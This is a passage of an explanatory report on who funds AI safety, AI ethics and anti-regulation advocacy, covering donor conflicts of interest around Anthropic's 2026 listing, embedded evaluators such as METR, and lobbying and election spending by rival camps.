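A field can also look more united than it is when people who disagree say nothing. In the invented field of 100 researchers, 55 were worried and 45 were not. If 20 of the 45 kept quiet for fear of losing a grant, the public would hear from 80 people, 69 per cent of them worried.

The best-known account of such fear comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk themselves. *Democratising Risk* (2021) argued that existing ways of studying the subject were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase the danger. When the paper came out, Cremer wrote that it was the 28th version and had been read by more than 20 reviewers. Some had disagreed respectfully and improved it. Others, often senior scholars, told the two in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open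 Philanthropy, and some of them tried to stop publication. Cremer and Kemp said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

The two also said they did not know whether the fears were justified, and Cremer's account doesn't describe any donor making a threat. The account is good evidence that senior people feared donors, but not that donors punished critics. Fear alone can have much the same effect as punishment, since a researcher who expects to lose a grant may drop a paper before any donor hears of it. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied publicly that he was sorry about what had happened and would be glad to fund serious criticism.

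Other members of the movement doubted that such offers would be enough. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, an anonymous essay, gives funding as the main reason for its anonymity. Its authors believed that prominent donors sincerely welcomed disagreement, but they had noticed that few fundamental critiques got grants and that grantmakers tended to think alike. In their view, the movement loves small corrections, such as a claim that one charity deserves a rating 12 per cent higher, but resists anyone who questions its basic approach or its leaders.

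Their best example is an essay entered in a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism. It discussed the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires like Sam Bankman-Fried, and the writer used a pseudonym to protect their career. The essay won nothing, and Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed later that year. The case shows that people with something important to say were afraid to sign it, though one essay that turned out to be right doesn't show that the judges were biased.

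The essay is weaker on how common the problem is. If few fundamental critiques win grants, that could be because donors reject them, hardly anyone proposes them, or the proposals are poor. Another reader of the forum where it appeared thought the movement was unusually open to criticism, and asked what major cases there were besides Cremer and Kemp's.

As many as four of the researchers quoted in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* withheld their names because they feared losing money or facing retaliation from funders linked to effective altruism. Two of them were biosecurity researchers who saw little or no evidence that AI would make biological attacks much more likely, and they worked at organisations those funders supported. Their case is awkward for both sides because donors funded organisations that employed sceptics, which the crudest version of SELECTION wouldn't predict, but the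 sceptics didn't feel free to speak openly.

Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, told Politico on the record that when she worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, her superiors repeatedly pressed researchers to concentrate on "global catastrophic biological risks" to win more grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that it had worked on large biological threats long before its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016, and that it did not work on existential risks. This only partly answers her complaint, which was about catastrophic risks, a much broader category than existential ones. If she is right, the money changed what researchers studied without changing their views.

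Some people avoid the problem by dropping the label. Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of complex systems at Delft University of Technology, told Politico that he no longer wants to call his work "AI safety" because "it's a tainted word now". He hasn't changed his mind or stopped his research, but surveys of people who say they work on AI safety will now miss him, and the remaining group will look a little more uniform.

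The pseudonymous essay proposes several remedies. Donors could pay known critics to write at length for a year, or support an independent foundation to investigate the movement. They could also reject the weakest applications and award some of the money by lottery among the rest. A lottery would make grants depend less on the donors' opinions, as long as sceptics applied. In the invented field of 1,000, a draw among everyone who was about to leave would have kept the worried share at around 10 per cent. But it would also have sent about nine-tenths of the money to people who thought the donor was wrong, which would be hard to accept for a donor who believes that AI could kill everyone.

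## Do the funders gain financially when AI risk is taken seriously?

Some funders could gain. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest donors to AI safety, were among Anthropic's first investors, and the company's stock market listing in November 2026 made their early stakes extremely valuable. Moskovitz moved his shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, so he won't profit personally, but the nonprofit will have more to spend if Anthropic does well. Fear of AI may help Anthropic by making its products look powerful and bringing in rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, but it may also lead governments to slow the company down.

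### From a grant to a shareholding

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. This was Open Philanthropy's first large tie to an AI company. The grant came with no shares, but Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and stayed until 2021. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. It wanted a say in how OpenAI handled safety, and it hoped that working with a leading lab would raise the "profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk.

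Open Philanthropy's explanation of its grant to OpenAI ends by disclosing personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers at the time, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had also relied heavily on its technical advisers when it named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two labs most worth getting close to. It consulted other labs and safety groups too, and it correctly judged that OpenAI would matter, but nobody outside could have known how much the friendships influenced the decision.

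The Amodeis and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic also invested. At least these four investors also fund work on AI safety. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX invested about $500 million the next year. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold those shares for more than $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

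Several people have held positions on both sides.

| Person | Role in the funded network | Role at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Ran Open Philanthropy and built its AI programme | OpenAI board, 2017–21; Anthropic staff since January 2025 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Main donor to Open Philanthropy | Nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy | Anthropic board until 2024 |
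| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND | Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founded the Alignment Research Center | OpenAI researcher; Anthropic trustee until 2024 |
| Zachary Robinson | Head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | One of Anthropic's first trustees |

The trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors, but its trustees own no shares, so Matheny had nothing to gain from a higher share price. However, he was a trustee in October 2023, when RAND staff were helping to draft an executive order that would regulate Anthropic. He left the trust that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, a sensible decision that he should have made two months earlier.

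The largest fortune close to Open Philanthropy's former leadership belongs to Daniela Amodei, Karnofsky's wife. She was a founder of Anthropic with a large shareholding for years while he was still at Open Philanthropy, and he disclosed in his essays that she owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He later joined Anthropic to work on safety strategy (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). Each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion the day after Anthropic's listing, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

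### Checking the $7 billion

On 14 September 2026, Kevin Bass (kevinnbass 2026) said on X that he had audited Anthropic's finances and wanted Congress to investigate. He wrote that Moskovitz had put Anthropic stock into the Good Ventures Foundation, and that the stock had risen in value from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion and now made up most of the foundation's portfolio.

Moskovitz's side confirms part of this. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes at length a *New York Times* report that put the stake at "billions of dollars". According to the report, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved the shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling them. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, would not name the nonprofit. Good Ventures is a plausible guess, but nobody has confirmed it.

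The size of Bass's figure is also plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, so $500 million would have been about 0.8 per cent of the company. At its last private share price before the listing, Anthropic was worth roughly seventeen times as much. An early stake would have grown somewhat less because the company kept issuing new shares, and Bass's figures imply about fifteenfold growth. If he used that last private price, the shares would have been worth about $11 billion at the offer price of $83. This comparison and the $11 billion estimate both depend on his starting figure of $500 million.

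Anthropic's prospectus is unlikely to settle the matter. American rules require a company to name its directors, its top executives, anyone selling shares in the offering, and shareholders who own more than 5 per cent of a class of its voting shares. A holder of less than 1 per cent that kept its shares would not appear. The Good Ventures Foundation's annual tax return is a better place to look, because American private foundations have to list their investments and their value.

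Less is public about Tallinn's stake. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports that his investment in Anthropic made him a billionaire. There is no public record of him making a transfer like Moskovitz's, so he may stand to gain personally, although he has already given away a lot of money.

The founders' pledges are much larger than either donor's stake. Their promise to give away 80 per cent of their shares was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. The company's filing describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). But if 1 per cent of the pledged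 money went to AI safety, that would be about $1.1 billion, slightly more than Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026.

The donors were funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so none of these shares can explain why they became interested in it. The shares could still affect what the donors do now.

### How alarm could help an AI company

Critics describe two ways for a company to profit from fear of its own product. One is advertising, because customers who hear that a model might threaten civilisation may conclude that it is capable enough for ordinary business work. The other is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

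The theory that warnings about AI serve as advertising is hard to test, because a capable model impresses customers whether or not anyone calls it dangerous. Anthropic's listing was the largest in history, at an offer price about 40 per cent above the last private price. It came ten weeks after Jacob Coxon said publicly that the company was gambling with people's lives. The warnings evidently did not ruin the sale, but investors may have ignored them and bought the shares for the company's revenue.

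Alarm about AI risk also creates problems for Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI. Such a ban would threaten Anthropic's core business plan. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a writer who worries about AI risk, concludes that this plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails.

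Deborah Raji argued to Politico in 2023 that licences for advanced AI, which Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley were then proposing, would strengthen the firms that already dominate the industry, because only a few companies would be able to meet the conditions. Those firms included OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy. Levine replied that the rules would place the heaviest burden on the largest companies.

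Levine and Raji can both be right, because they measure the burden differently. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in staff, testing and lawyers. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate the licence would cost it about 0.03 per cent of its annual revenue. A start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would have to spend 20 per cent. If the law exempted every company with annual revenue below $500 million, the start-up would pay nothing, and no company that had to comply would spend more than 4 per cent. Levine's reply is therefore strongest for rules with an exemption like this, and Raji's objection is strongest for a licence that every company needs.

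### What the companies and donors supported

The largest labs have mostly not welcomed the laws proposed by people alarmed about AI risk. This suggests that the alarm is not mainly a way to get regulation that helps the labs.

| Proposal | AI companies | AI safety groups and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing, 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft supported the idea | Matheny, Paul Scharre and Jeff Alstott supported it |
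| California's SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta objected; Anthropic asked for changes, then gave cautious support | The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it |
| Federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Anthropic opposed the ban; OpenAI wanted federal policy to override state rules | Many groups opposed the ban |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead | Safety groups co-sponsored it |

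Licensing is the critics' best example. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended it to Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee in May 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of its competitors. Two years later, when competitors had largely caught up, he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a powerful model would be disastrous. Licensing may have been useful to OpenAI only while it was ahead, but the politics had also changed, and a company may support regulation in general because it sounds responsible.

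SB 1047 counts against the view that the donors were serving their investment in Anthropic, because the safety groups wanted a stricter law than Anthropic did. The California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to act against a company before harm occurred, and the bill's supporters gave up much of that power to win votes.

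Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits the capture theory somewhat better. The company said the law would formalise practices that it and other leading labs already followed, such as publishing a safety framework, so the law required little change from Anthropic and prevented competitors from doing less. But SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it does little to keep new companies out. It disadvantages large firms with weaker safety practices, as a safety law should.

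### Reasons to play the danger down

A donor with AI shares also has a financial reason to keep quiet about AI risk. If Moskovitz's former stake in Anthropic is worth about $11 billion, a 10 per cent fall in the company's share price would cost the nonprofit that now owns the stake about $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving spends on AI in a year. A grantmaker who expected money from that stake might hesitate to fund a campaign to halt Anthropic's research.

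So far Moskovitz hasn't behaved that way. On the day of the listing, he said that he and Tuna had "invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. He and Tallinn also helped fund PauseAI Global, which wants to stop the development of more powerful models. Both positions could reduce the value of the shares, so they are evidence of sincerity.

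Moskovitz's motive isn't clear from the wording of his appeal. He asked everyone on the frontier to slow down, and a slowdown that binds every company might suit the current leaders. But anyone who believes that a race is dangerous would also want all the companies to slow down together. Anthropic takes a similar position. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

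Anthropic has more to lose from alarm now that it is a public company. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, describes the pressure on it from shareholders who want profits. Its prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this may not be more advertising. Companies list everything that could go wrong in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over a risk that was left out. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot" in the document and tries to sound like a normal company.

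Many of the people whom critics associate with Anthropic have turned against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". If donors funded warnings about AI to raise Anthropic's share price, much of their money did not serve that purpose.

### The evaluators inside the labs

These conflicts are more than a matter of motive, because the public increasingly relies on evaluators to say whether a model is safe. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, much the same access as its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*). The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

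Anthropic and OpenAI set different terms for publication. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can insist on narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's four assessors publish independently, but each agrees on a scope with the company, which can remove confidential information and ask for delays. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a report published a month after a model's release is too late to stop anyone from using the model.

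Bass thinks METR isn't independent. He says that Good Ventures funds much of the network around METR and that the foundation's wealth depends on Anthropic's shares, so METR can't risk damaging the company. He concludes that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll".

That conclusion is wrong as stated. When a foundation sells shares, the buyers supply the money, not the company, and Anthropic can't cut off METR's income by telling Good Ventures to stop giving. METR has also had other donors. In 2024 it received $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many wealthy people. Up to 2025, METR accepted free access and computing credits from AI companies, but no payment for its evaluations.

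Bass's weaker claim, that METR's future income is tied to the success of a company it evaluates, is reasonable. Stan makes a similar point about Redwood Research and calls independent scrutiny of AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If Anthropic's founders keep their pledges, the problem will grow, because they could become some of the largest donors to the groups that inspect the company.

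Bass says METR can't risk harming Anthropic, but he also says METR's funders pay for a stream of frightening stories about AI. Protecting Anthropic and paying for these stories can serve the same financial interest only if the stories raise Anthropic's value, since the funders would lose money if the stories lowered it.

The personal ties are at least as close as the financial ones. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Christiano, had once shared a house with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei. People who have been friends for a decade may give each other the benefit of the doubt without thinking about money. But METR has also published findings that AI companies probably didn't welcome. In a randomised trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The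 result was also inconvenient for people who expected AI to transform the economy very soon, including many of METR's own supporters.

Goodfire, one of the four groups assessing OpenAI, has a different conflict of interest. Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Anthropic all took part in its 2025 funding round, and Menlo and Lightspeed also own shares in Anthropic. Goodfire is therefore partly owned by OpenAI's chief rival, and if money influences its judgement, it might be too harsh on OpenAI. Critics who look only for links between safety groups and the labs they inspect would miss this.

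Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Banks' fees fund many of those examiners, so industry money doesn't by itself destroy their independence. But a bank can't choose its examiner, end the arrangement or decide what the examiner may see, whereas Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily. Unless a law requires that access, METR has some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, whoever pays METR's salaries.

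### What disclosure and recusal can do

Disclosure would easily settle several of these questions. Moskovitz and Tuna could name the nonprofit that holds their Anthropic shares and say how much of the proceeds will go to AI safety. Evaluators could list their donors and state in every report whether the company they evaluated removed anything that affected the conclusions. A congressional aide who hears from METR, Redwood and a RAND researcher could then see how much of their funding comes from the same sources.

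In August 2017, five months after it described Karnofsky's ties to the Amodeis, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such relationships with its grants and took most of the older disclosures off its website. Its policy was to consider conflicts internally, and it did not require staff who had them to withdraw from the decision. Open Philanthropy was asking the public to trust that it had weighed its own conflicts fairly, though there is a case for privacy, since many of the relationships in a field this small are friendships and romances.

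Disclosure can also backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had volunteers estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A guessing game is very different from AI policy, but the result is a good reason not to assume that disclosing a financial interest corrects the bias it creates.

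Recusal works when only one person has a conflict of interest. Karnofsky could have left the OpenAI grant to colleagues who didn't live with OpenAI's researchers, as Matheny later gave up his role at Anthropic. When the institution itself owns the shares, every employee has the same conflict, so the remedy is instead to sell the shares and spread the money across other investments. Selling wouldn't change which experts the donors prefer, since Open Philanthropy was already choosing people who shared its concerns before Anthropic existed.

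The most promising remedy for evaluators is to change who hires them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported dirty plants as clean. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some plants were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. False reports fell sharply, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

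A government could do something similar by charging AI companies a fee and assigning evaluators itself. Rechecking would be harder than in Gujarat, where an inspector could measure the smoke again, because two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is scheming or just confused. The government would also need people who know how to test frontier models, and for now many of them work for the labs or for groups funded by the same few donors.

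## Are the rival camps funded too?

Yes, the rival camps are funded too. Large American foundations support the best-known AI ethics institutes. Technology investors and the political network of the oil billionaire Charles Koch pay for much of the advocacy against AI regulation, and AI companies fund many university computer scientists. AI safety now gets far more philanthropic money than AI ethics, and over half of the safety money comes from one donor. Opponents of regulation have the most direct commercial interest in the outcome, but outsiders can't tell how much they spend because several of their groups don't have to name their donors.

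### The foundations behind AI ethics

Wealthy backers began funding AI ethics at about the same time as AI safety. In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, Reid Hoffman and others announced a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, based mainly at MIT and Harvard. AI safety groups had spent $6.6 million in 2016, but the new fund was to last several years, so the yearly sums were closer than these figures suggest.

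Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, soon accused AI ethics of being manufactured too. In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), Ochigame argued that technology companies had promoted academic work on ethics so they could offer voluntary principles and avoid binding laws. Ochigame had seen some of this firsthand, but relied heavily on the experience of one laboratory. The field also went on to produce some of the companies' harshest critics, so if the companies were trying to buy its support, they largely failed. The Intercept, which published the essay, depended on money from Pierre Omidyar, whose network had helped pay for the fund.

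Companies helped start some of the institutes. The Microsoft researcher danah boyd launched Data & Society with a gift from the company. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google founded the AI Now Institute in 2017. Both institutes later received money from foundations such as Ford and MacArthur.

Timnit Gebru's career shows why researchers might prefer foundation money to company money. She was co-leading Google's ethical AI team in 2020 when the company told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take her name off it. She says Google then fired her, while Google says she resigned. A year later she opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from Ford, MacArthur and other foundations. Like Bengio when he launched LawZero, she was already a recognized expert, so the money only added to her influence.

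The largest commitment came in October 2025, when ten foundations launched the coalition Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. MacArthur and the Omidyar Network lead it, and Ford, Mozilla and the Kapor Foundation are among the members. The pledge averages $100 million a year, about an eighteenth of what AI safety donors expect to give in 2026. The comparison is rough because the ten foundations also make separate AI grants, which would narrow the gap, but part of the Humanity AI money will go to education, the arts and other work that produces few experts on AI's harms.

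These foundations also select whom they fund. A researcher who thinks extinction is the main danger from AI would probably have little chance of a grant for work on labour rights or surveillance. Their grantees become recognised authorities much as AI safety researchers do. The AI Now Institute lists three *Guardian* stories from 15 September 2026 alone among its press coverage. Coxon's warning also gave an audience to Amba Kak, the institute's co-executive director, who said in one of these stories that the doomsday headlines let AI companies present themselves as the only people able to fix problems they had created.

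The foundations have some commercial ties. Mozilla gets most of its revenue from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Mozilla's browser. The Ford Foundation bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares when FTX's administrators sold them in 2024. Still, most of Ford's wealth doesn't depend on AI, and it is hard to argue that the foundation funds research on biased algorithms to raise the value of a small holding.

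### Company money in universities

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, is the best-known attempt to count company money in universities. It compares technology companies with the tobacco firms that once paid scientists to cast doubt on the harm from smoking. Among computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto whose funding the Abdallas could trace, 52 per cent had taken money from large technology companies while on the faculty. Including earlier support, such as a doctoral scholarship or a past job, the figure was 84 per cent.

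The proportions were higher among the 33 professors who had published on AI ethics. Nineteen of them had received company money as faculty members, and 32 had received it at some point in their careers.

These counts show who had contact with company money, but not how it affected them. A single small gift counts as much as years of salary, and the Abdallas had too few unfunded professors to show what ethicists would think without the money. Geoffrey Hinton, who taught at Toronto, worked for Google for ten years and then became one of the most prominent people to warn about AI. The study is better evidence about who is available to give independent advice, since a government looking at these four universities would have found only one AI ethicist with no history of company money.

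Company funding grew quickly in the years before the Abdallas published their study. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias*, Max Gnewuch and colleagues (2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with company funding rose from less than 2 per cent in 2015 to more than 11 per cent in 2020. Those papers also increasingly cited one another, as critics complain AI safety papers do.

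Companies influence research even more by hiring the researchers. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. If company scientists play down catastrophic risk, it may be because they know the technology well, because their salaries depend on it, or because people worried about the risk chose not to join. Outsiders have as much trouble telling these explanations apart for company scientists as they do for Open Philanthropy's fellows.

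### Who pays the opponents of regulation?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose map of AI safety donors David Sacks used, has worked with the Abundance Institute, one of the think tanks that oppose heavy regulation. The institute published *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024), which she wrote with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Taylor Barkley, the Abundance Institute's director of public policy. They argue that frightening language can push politicians to adopt rules that block useful inventions, but concede that algorithms "can pose real threats" and that many critics of AI argue calmly.

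The report's examples include Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Dan Hendrycks, who all have ties to safety donors. They also include Peggy Noonan, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist who wanted AI paused for a few years, and Michael Cuenco, an editor at *American Affairs* who called for an indefinite ban. Neither Noonan nor Cuenco has any obvious connection to those donors, which is some evidence that people can become very alarmed about AI without a grant.

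LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, describes the Abundance Institute as "Koch-backed" in its profile of Neil Chilson. Chilson has held posts at the institute and at Stand Together Trust, a grantmaker in the Koch network. The profile establishes a connection, but it gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how much the institute depends on Koch money.

None of this means that Weiss-Blatt is a Koch employee. Her online CV, *about me*, lists university scholarships, a research fellowship at the University of Southern California and earlier work in corporate public relations, but no funder for her newsletter, *AI Panic*. She has also criticised the industry in an article called "The Tech PR Template for Attacking Whistleblowers". She asks journalists to say which network a warning comes from. By the same rule, anyone who cites her figures should mention that a think tank opposed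 to strict AI rules has published her work.

The Koch network's interest in AI is partly commercial. According to DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* (2025), Koch, Inc. uses AI across its refineries and factories, has invested in cloud computing and started to build data centres. Data centres also need a lot of electricity, some of it from the natural gas that Koch companies handle. Americans for Prosperity, a campaign group that Koch money supports, told the Trump administration in March 2025 that more than 800 state proposals to regulate AI were "couched in fear of the technology". It also asked for fewer restrictions on the power supply for data centres. DeSmog campaigns against fossil fuel interests, but it took the group's positions from the group's own documents.

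Dean Ball's career resembles those of the RAND staff who helped with Biden's executive order. Ball was a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank that has received millions of dollars from a Koch foundation. He then joined the White House, where he was "intimately involved in the drafting" of Trump's AI Action Plan. He later became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, whose supporters include Stand Together Trust. Anyone who thinks RAND's donors made its role in 2023 improper should have the same worry about Ball's role in 2025. The evidence that Koch money changed Ball's views is no stronger than the evidence that Open Philanthropy's money changed Jeff Alstott's.

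### Spokespeople and influencers

Nathan Leamer is closer to what critics mean by a manufactured expert. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* describes him as a prominent voice on technology policy through a group called the Digital First Project. Congressional committees and the White House have quoted him, and he has written numerous op-eds. While looking into Digital First, Transformer found that the political consultancy Targeted Victory had set up a nonprofit, American Resolve, which appeared to be a way of sending money back to Targeted Victory. Leamer now runs Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the super PAC Leading the Future. (A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates.)

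People with a title like Leamer's get asked to comment, whatever they know. When the *New York Post* covered the Bull Moose Project's figures on safety donors, it quoted Leamer on the "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". Pixel Envy noticed that the article didn't mention who funds Build American AI. NBC made a similar omission with its Tarbell fellow, but later added a disclosure. Transformer also has an interest in discrediting Leamer, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

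Build American AI also pays influencers, as the Future of Life Institute does. A marketing agency working for it offered Taylor Lorenz, a *Wired* reporter, $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI, and she wrote about the offer. At that price, the $100,000 a month that the Future of Life Institute plans to spend on creators would buy 20 videos. Tech Oversight (2026), from a campaign group that itself started with Omidyar money, reproduced her account, including a sample script in which the speaker worries that China will get data about "me and my kids" and ends by declaring for "Team USA!!!" This script supplied a complete opinion, whereas the Frame Fellowship let its video makers choose their own subjects for much of the time.

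Some of the industry's allies have gone into publishing. Creative Collaboration's *An OpenAI-linked news outlet appears to be entirely AI-generated* (2026) reports an investigation of a site called The Wire by Acutus, which had nearly 100 articles on technology, energy, health and other subjects. The investigation found that AI had written almost all of the site's content, although the site described its work as "collaborative journalism". Tarbell, by contrast, trains human reporters and names its larger donors.

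### Who was behind the September backlash?

The Wire investigation appeared in Model Republic, which later looked into the attacks on AI safety that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linked AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised the evaluator METR or argued that existing liability law made new rules unnecessary. All nine were long-standing and rose sharply after Coxon resigned.

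Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House. Johnston names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future, and Alliance for the Future, an anti-regulation group that doesn't disclose its donors. He also lists the White House, the *All-In* podcast, and Innovation Council Action, a pro-Trump group that promotes AI. A few other commentators had uncertain links to the industry.

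People with no known industry ties also posted heavily, including Brian Roemmele, a technology commentator, and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". Jim Stewartson, on the left, dismissed safety fears as industry hype. That argument is almost the reverse of Leading the Future's, so the super PAC is unlikely to have supplied it.

The analysis is good evidence that people with money at stake joined in and spread the attacks, but it doesn't show that they organised them. Coxon's thread had 173 million views, so people had a reason to post in the same week without coordinating. Evidence of coordination would include payments, shared drafts or several accounts posting the same unusual wording within minutes. Johnston also picked accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his sample can't show how much of the wider criticism came from industry. A matching search of the accounts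 that spread Coxon's warning would provide a useful comparison, and would presumably find many people with ties to safety donors.

Johnston has a side in this dispute. Nonzero (2026), a podcast, introduced him as a member of The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic. The Midas Project calls itself a watchdog that works to "counter corporate propaganda", and OpenAI sent it a subpoena in 2025 asking about its funding. If safety donors support it, that may have influenced which accounts Johnston chose to investigate. The tweets are public, so his critics can repeat the search. He accepts that AI safety groups have plenty of money and deserve scepticism.

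### The camps side by side

The figures below are the closest available match, but they measure somewhat different things. The AI safety total is what donors expect to give in one year, the AI ethics total is a five-year pledge, and the university figure is a share of papers.

| Camp | Money for research and advocacy | Main sources | 2026 election spending | What outsiders can't see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
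| AI safety | $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | Coefficient Giving (54%) | $44.4 million, together with AI populists | Some donors to Horizon and to Public First Action |
| AI ethics | $500 million over five years | Ten foundations in Humanity AI | None | The total of the foundations' separate AI grants |
| Opponents of regulation | No reliable total | AI investors, AI executives and the Koch network | $27.9 million | Donors to Innovation Council Action and some donors to Build American AI |
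| University AI research | No reliable total; companies funded over 11% of papers at leading conferences in 2020 | Governments and technology companies | None | Gifts that professors don't list |

The election figures come from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), which took them from Transformer's campaign finance tracker on 6 November. Transformer's funding matters less here than usual, because anyone can check the federal filings the tracker relies on. The "AI populists" in the first row mainly object to who controls AI. Their committees draw on technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, so it would be wrong to attribute all of the $44.4 million to people who fear extinction.

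Much of the AI safety side's political money came from an AI company, Anthropic, which gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit behind two of the super PACs. On the other side, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI staff objected. They also put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million by mid-October, which is more than the later figure for its whole side, so the two counts must define spending differently.

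Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025, according to Pixel Envy, but by October 2026 it had spent less than a quarter of that and had a little over $20 million in cash. Some of the rest may have been pledges, or may have gone to Build American AI and other work that doesn't appear in election filings.

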